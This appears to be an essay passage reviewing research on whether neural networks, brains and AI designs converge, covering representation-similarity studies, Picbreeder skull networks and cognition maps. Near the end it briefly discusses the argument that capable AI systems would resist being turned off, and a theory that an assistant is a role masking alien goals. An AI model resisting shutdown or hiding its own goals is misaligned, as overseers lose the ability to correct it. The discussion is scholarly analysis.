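Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some ways of measuring similarity between networks give larger networks higher scores by chance. Some measures compare all the distances between items at once, and these scores rise when a network uses longer lists of numbers to represent each item. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 40 allow 1,600, which makes a lucky match more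 likely.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then tested the agreement about neighbours with much larger collections of images and captions. A set of 1,024 items that includes a photograph of a car may contain only a few other vehicles, so the photograph can easily have the same nearest neighbours in both networks. In a set of millions, its nearest neighbours in the vision network might be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language network might be cars of the same model.

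| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 per cent of the set | About 0.135 | Roughly unchanged |

Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the fall reflects a real difference in how image and text networks arrange fine detail. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, on measures of reasoning and knowledge, newer and stronger models no longer followed the earlier trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

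More recent work disputes how much these tests rule out. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates which items are related from how far apart they are. It links all the items by the shortest possible set of connections, called a minimum spanning tree, and finds that these links are increasingly shared across networks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier ones.

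Shi and colleagues argue that the studies seem to conflict because some use stricter tests than others. Finding the ten nearest items among millions is a more demanding test than finding ten among a thousand. They also found that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the relationship between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges "remains open".

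The most consistent result across the tests is a modest one: vision and language networks sort the world into similar broad categories. This partly supports Minsky, but the networks could have learned those categories from us, since people choose what to photograph and write the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the measured agreement comes from spurious correlations, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but argues that there is no reason to explain this by a Platonic reality. Networks trained on shared human data could agree closely even if other intelligent species would divide up the world quite differently.

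### The same skull from two different networks

Two networks can also produce the same output with very different internal workings. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied a network that draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents, and the program made altered copies. Each image came from a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position.

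Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout but random connection strengths, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks produced effectively identical images.

These networks are so small that the researchers could draw what every unit was doing. In the bred network, the left and right sides of the skull shared most of their machinery, and separate units corresponded to features such as the mouth and eyes. Changing one connection could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network built the two sides separately and did not represent their symmetry until its final layer. Changing its connections produced only meaningless distortions. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

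The experiment is unusually good evidence for contingency because both networks had the same layout and did the same job. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) discusses this work and explains that networks whose outputs look equivalent can still respond differently when someone intervenes inside them.

But drawing one small image is an easy task with many possible solutions. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that must do many things well, so the skull example does not refute their hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar hidden disorder. They point out that GPT-3, a 2020 model, did arithmetic better with some kinds of object than with others. This is much weaker evidence than inspecting every unit would provide.

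Kumar and colleagues expect an evolutionary search for one fixed target to produce disorder too, so the finding does not show that evolution inherently produces more orderly minds than gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and could follow whatever looked interesting, so an image of an egg might lead to a teapot. If that freedom made the difference, the path a search takes can affect the design even when the result is the same.

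### Did engineers invent the same features independently?

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, April 2026) compares the history of AI design with biological evolution. It lists 14 features, each invented three to five times by different research groups. These include *attention*, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, *gating*, which controls what information passes through, and *normalization*, which keeps signals within a manageable range.

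The list does poorly on Powell and Mariscal's test of independence. Under Spiro's stricter criterion, inventions count as separate if they come from different fields of application and share no authors, which reduces the origins of attention from five to four. But if an engineer read about attention in a language model and built a version for images, that version would still count as separate. This is more like a bacterium picking up a useful plasmid from its neighbour than the separate evolution of eyes in octopuses and vertebrates. Spiro acknowledges that researchers read one another's work and treats the counts as upper limits.

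The comparisons with biology are also not very specific. Spiro likens attention to camera eyes because both gather information selectively, and gating to ion channels in cells because both control a flow. Attention and an eye share only a broad description of what they do, unlike two camera eyes.

Like other catalogues of convergence, this one lacks a proper denominator. Spiro divides the number of inventions in AI by about 20 major research groups, does the same for biology with millions of species, and concludes that convergence is about 50,000 times more intense in AI. Most of that difference comes from dividing by 20 in one case and by millions in the other. To estimate how likely the invention of attention was, we would need to know how many groups faced the problem it solves without having heard of the solution, and there may have been few such groups.

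The features may still be good solutions that most engineers would eventually find. Normalization may well be widely useful, since any network with many layers needs to keep its signals from becoming too large or too small. But while the list shows that these ideas were useful enough to spread or reappear, it doesn't show that each would have arisen without the others.

### Why language models are poor replays of evolution

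Language models are not a fair replay of the evolution of intelligence, because a fair replay would have no access to the original result and these models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A model that reasons about causes or understands a joke may have learned to do so from people who already could.

Language models also seem to inherit human mistakes. Spiro describes a companion study in which three leading models made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so agreement among the models is not independent confirmation. The topics on which they went wrong resembled those that had misled human forecasters before ChatGPT existed.

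The same problem affects comparisons with the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes testing the Platonic hypothesis by checking whether larger and more capable models resemble brains more closely. For language models, such a result would be hard to interpret because human brains produced the text the models learn from.

The designs are not independent either. Solé and Seoane conclude that brains and AI are alike partly because of convergence and partly because engineers borrowed from neuroscience. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when

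*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … > θ.

Each *s* is 1 if an incoming neuron is active and 0 if not, each *w* is the strength of that connection, and θ is the threshold. Artificial networks use similar units because they descend from this model. Networks of genes that switch one another on and off also respond to thresholds, and no engineer designed them, so they are better evidence that threshold units are widely useful.

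Vision networks give mixed evidence of convergence. Engineers took the idea of processing images in stages from research on the visual system. But they did not specify what every unit should detect, and after training, some units respond much like neurons in the human visual system. Early layers often learn to detect edges, as cells in the retina do. Solé and Seoane cite work suggesting that edges are the simplest and most prominent features of natural images, which would explain why both systems detect them.

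Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, think brains and artificial networks resemble each other because both are under pressure to use features that stay reliable when the surroundings change. A system that recognises cows by the grass around them will make mistakes on a beach, and storing a list of exceptions takes more and more memory. Dittrich and Kinne accept that similar images, similar tasks and borrowed designs might explain the resemblance instead. To find out, they suggest keeping the data and design fixed while varying the changes of surroundings that a network is exposed to. If they are right, networks exposed to the changes an animal would encounter should become more brainlike, even if they are no more accurate on ordinary images.

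Solé and Seoane's comparison of wiring is probably more independent. In both brains and computer chips, the number of connections between a block of *N* components and everything outside it grows roughly in proportion to *N*^*p*, where *p* is between 0 and 1. If *p* were 0.75, a block 16 times larger would need only eight times as many outside connections. Chip designers had their own reasons to save space and wire, so they had little need to copy the brain. But the similarity is only in how parts are connected, and a chip can fit the rule without being able to think.

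Even without copying, human habits could push AI towards familiar designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that ideas suited to existing computer chips have an advantage. An AI industry with different goals and hardware might have built something else.

### The empty parts of the map

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) try to map the kinds of cognition that exist. One map arranges cells, slime moulds, organs and engineered tissues by the complexity of their structure, computation and development. A second covers systems with neurons, including artificial ones, and a third covers partnerships between people and AI. In all three, known systems form clusters with large gaps between them.

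Conway Morris might take the gaps as evidence that few designs work, and Gould as evidence that history has produced only a few of the possible designs. Solé and colleagues think that contingency, physical limits and the limits of current engineering all play a part. They regard the gaps in the first map as unoccupied so far, not impossible. The maps also depend on judgement, since the researchers chose the axes and placed systems relative to one another without an exact scale. Filling a gap with a working system would be good evidence that it had been empty because of history, not physics, but a gap that stays empty is much weaker evidence that physics rules it out.

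Existing AI already differs from living intelligence in important ways. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes tadpoles that could learn from what they saw through eyes transplanted onto their tails, even though the eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of directly to the brain. Pezzulo and Levin argue that living things owe this flexibility to parts that build themselves and solve their own problems, whereas today's AI mostly works differently. If they are right, some kinds of competence do not require a design like life's, though others might.

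### Competence, design and motives

AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics, so in that field at least, a different kind of search has produced competence that matches or exceeds ours. This is a match at the level of problems solved. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, so the proof alone does not show whether the system reasoned as a mathematician would. Comparing which problems people and AI systems find hard, and what kinds of mistakes they make, would reveal more about their methods. Even if they share a method, the AI system might have learned it from the mathematics in its training data.

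In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI could differ from us in its abilities, its goals or its concepts, and that one difference does not imply the others. They suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Two networks might even converge on the same distinction, which would be convergence among optimizers but not on a humanlike mind. Evidence that AI systems are becoming more like each other therefore does not show that they are becoming more like us. Pierucci and colleagues propose ways to look for such distinctions but have not shown that they exist.

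Motives might converge for a different reason. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means. A species that wants to protect its young and one that wants to build monuments both have reason to stay alive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that one version of this argument, which concludes that AI systems would resist being turned off, needs substantial extra assumptions. It is not clear, for example, that every capable system has goals it tries to achieve as fully as possible. Even if the thesis is right, it predicts convergence only on means, so it is compatible with McShea's view that reasoning converges more readily than wants.

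Current language models can't settle whether any capable optimizer would arrive at a cognitive design like ours. Pierucci and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns from text to imitate many kinds of character, and further training then selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. On a rival theory, the assistant is only a role that an underlying system plays, and that system's own goals might be alien to us. If the first theory is right, a language model's humanlike motives come from human writers and from the developers who chose the character, so they are poor evidence of what an optimizer would produce without those influences.
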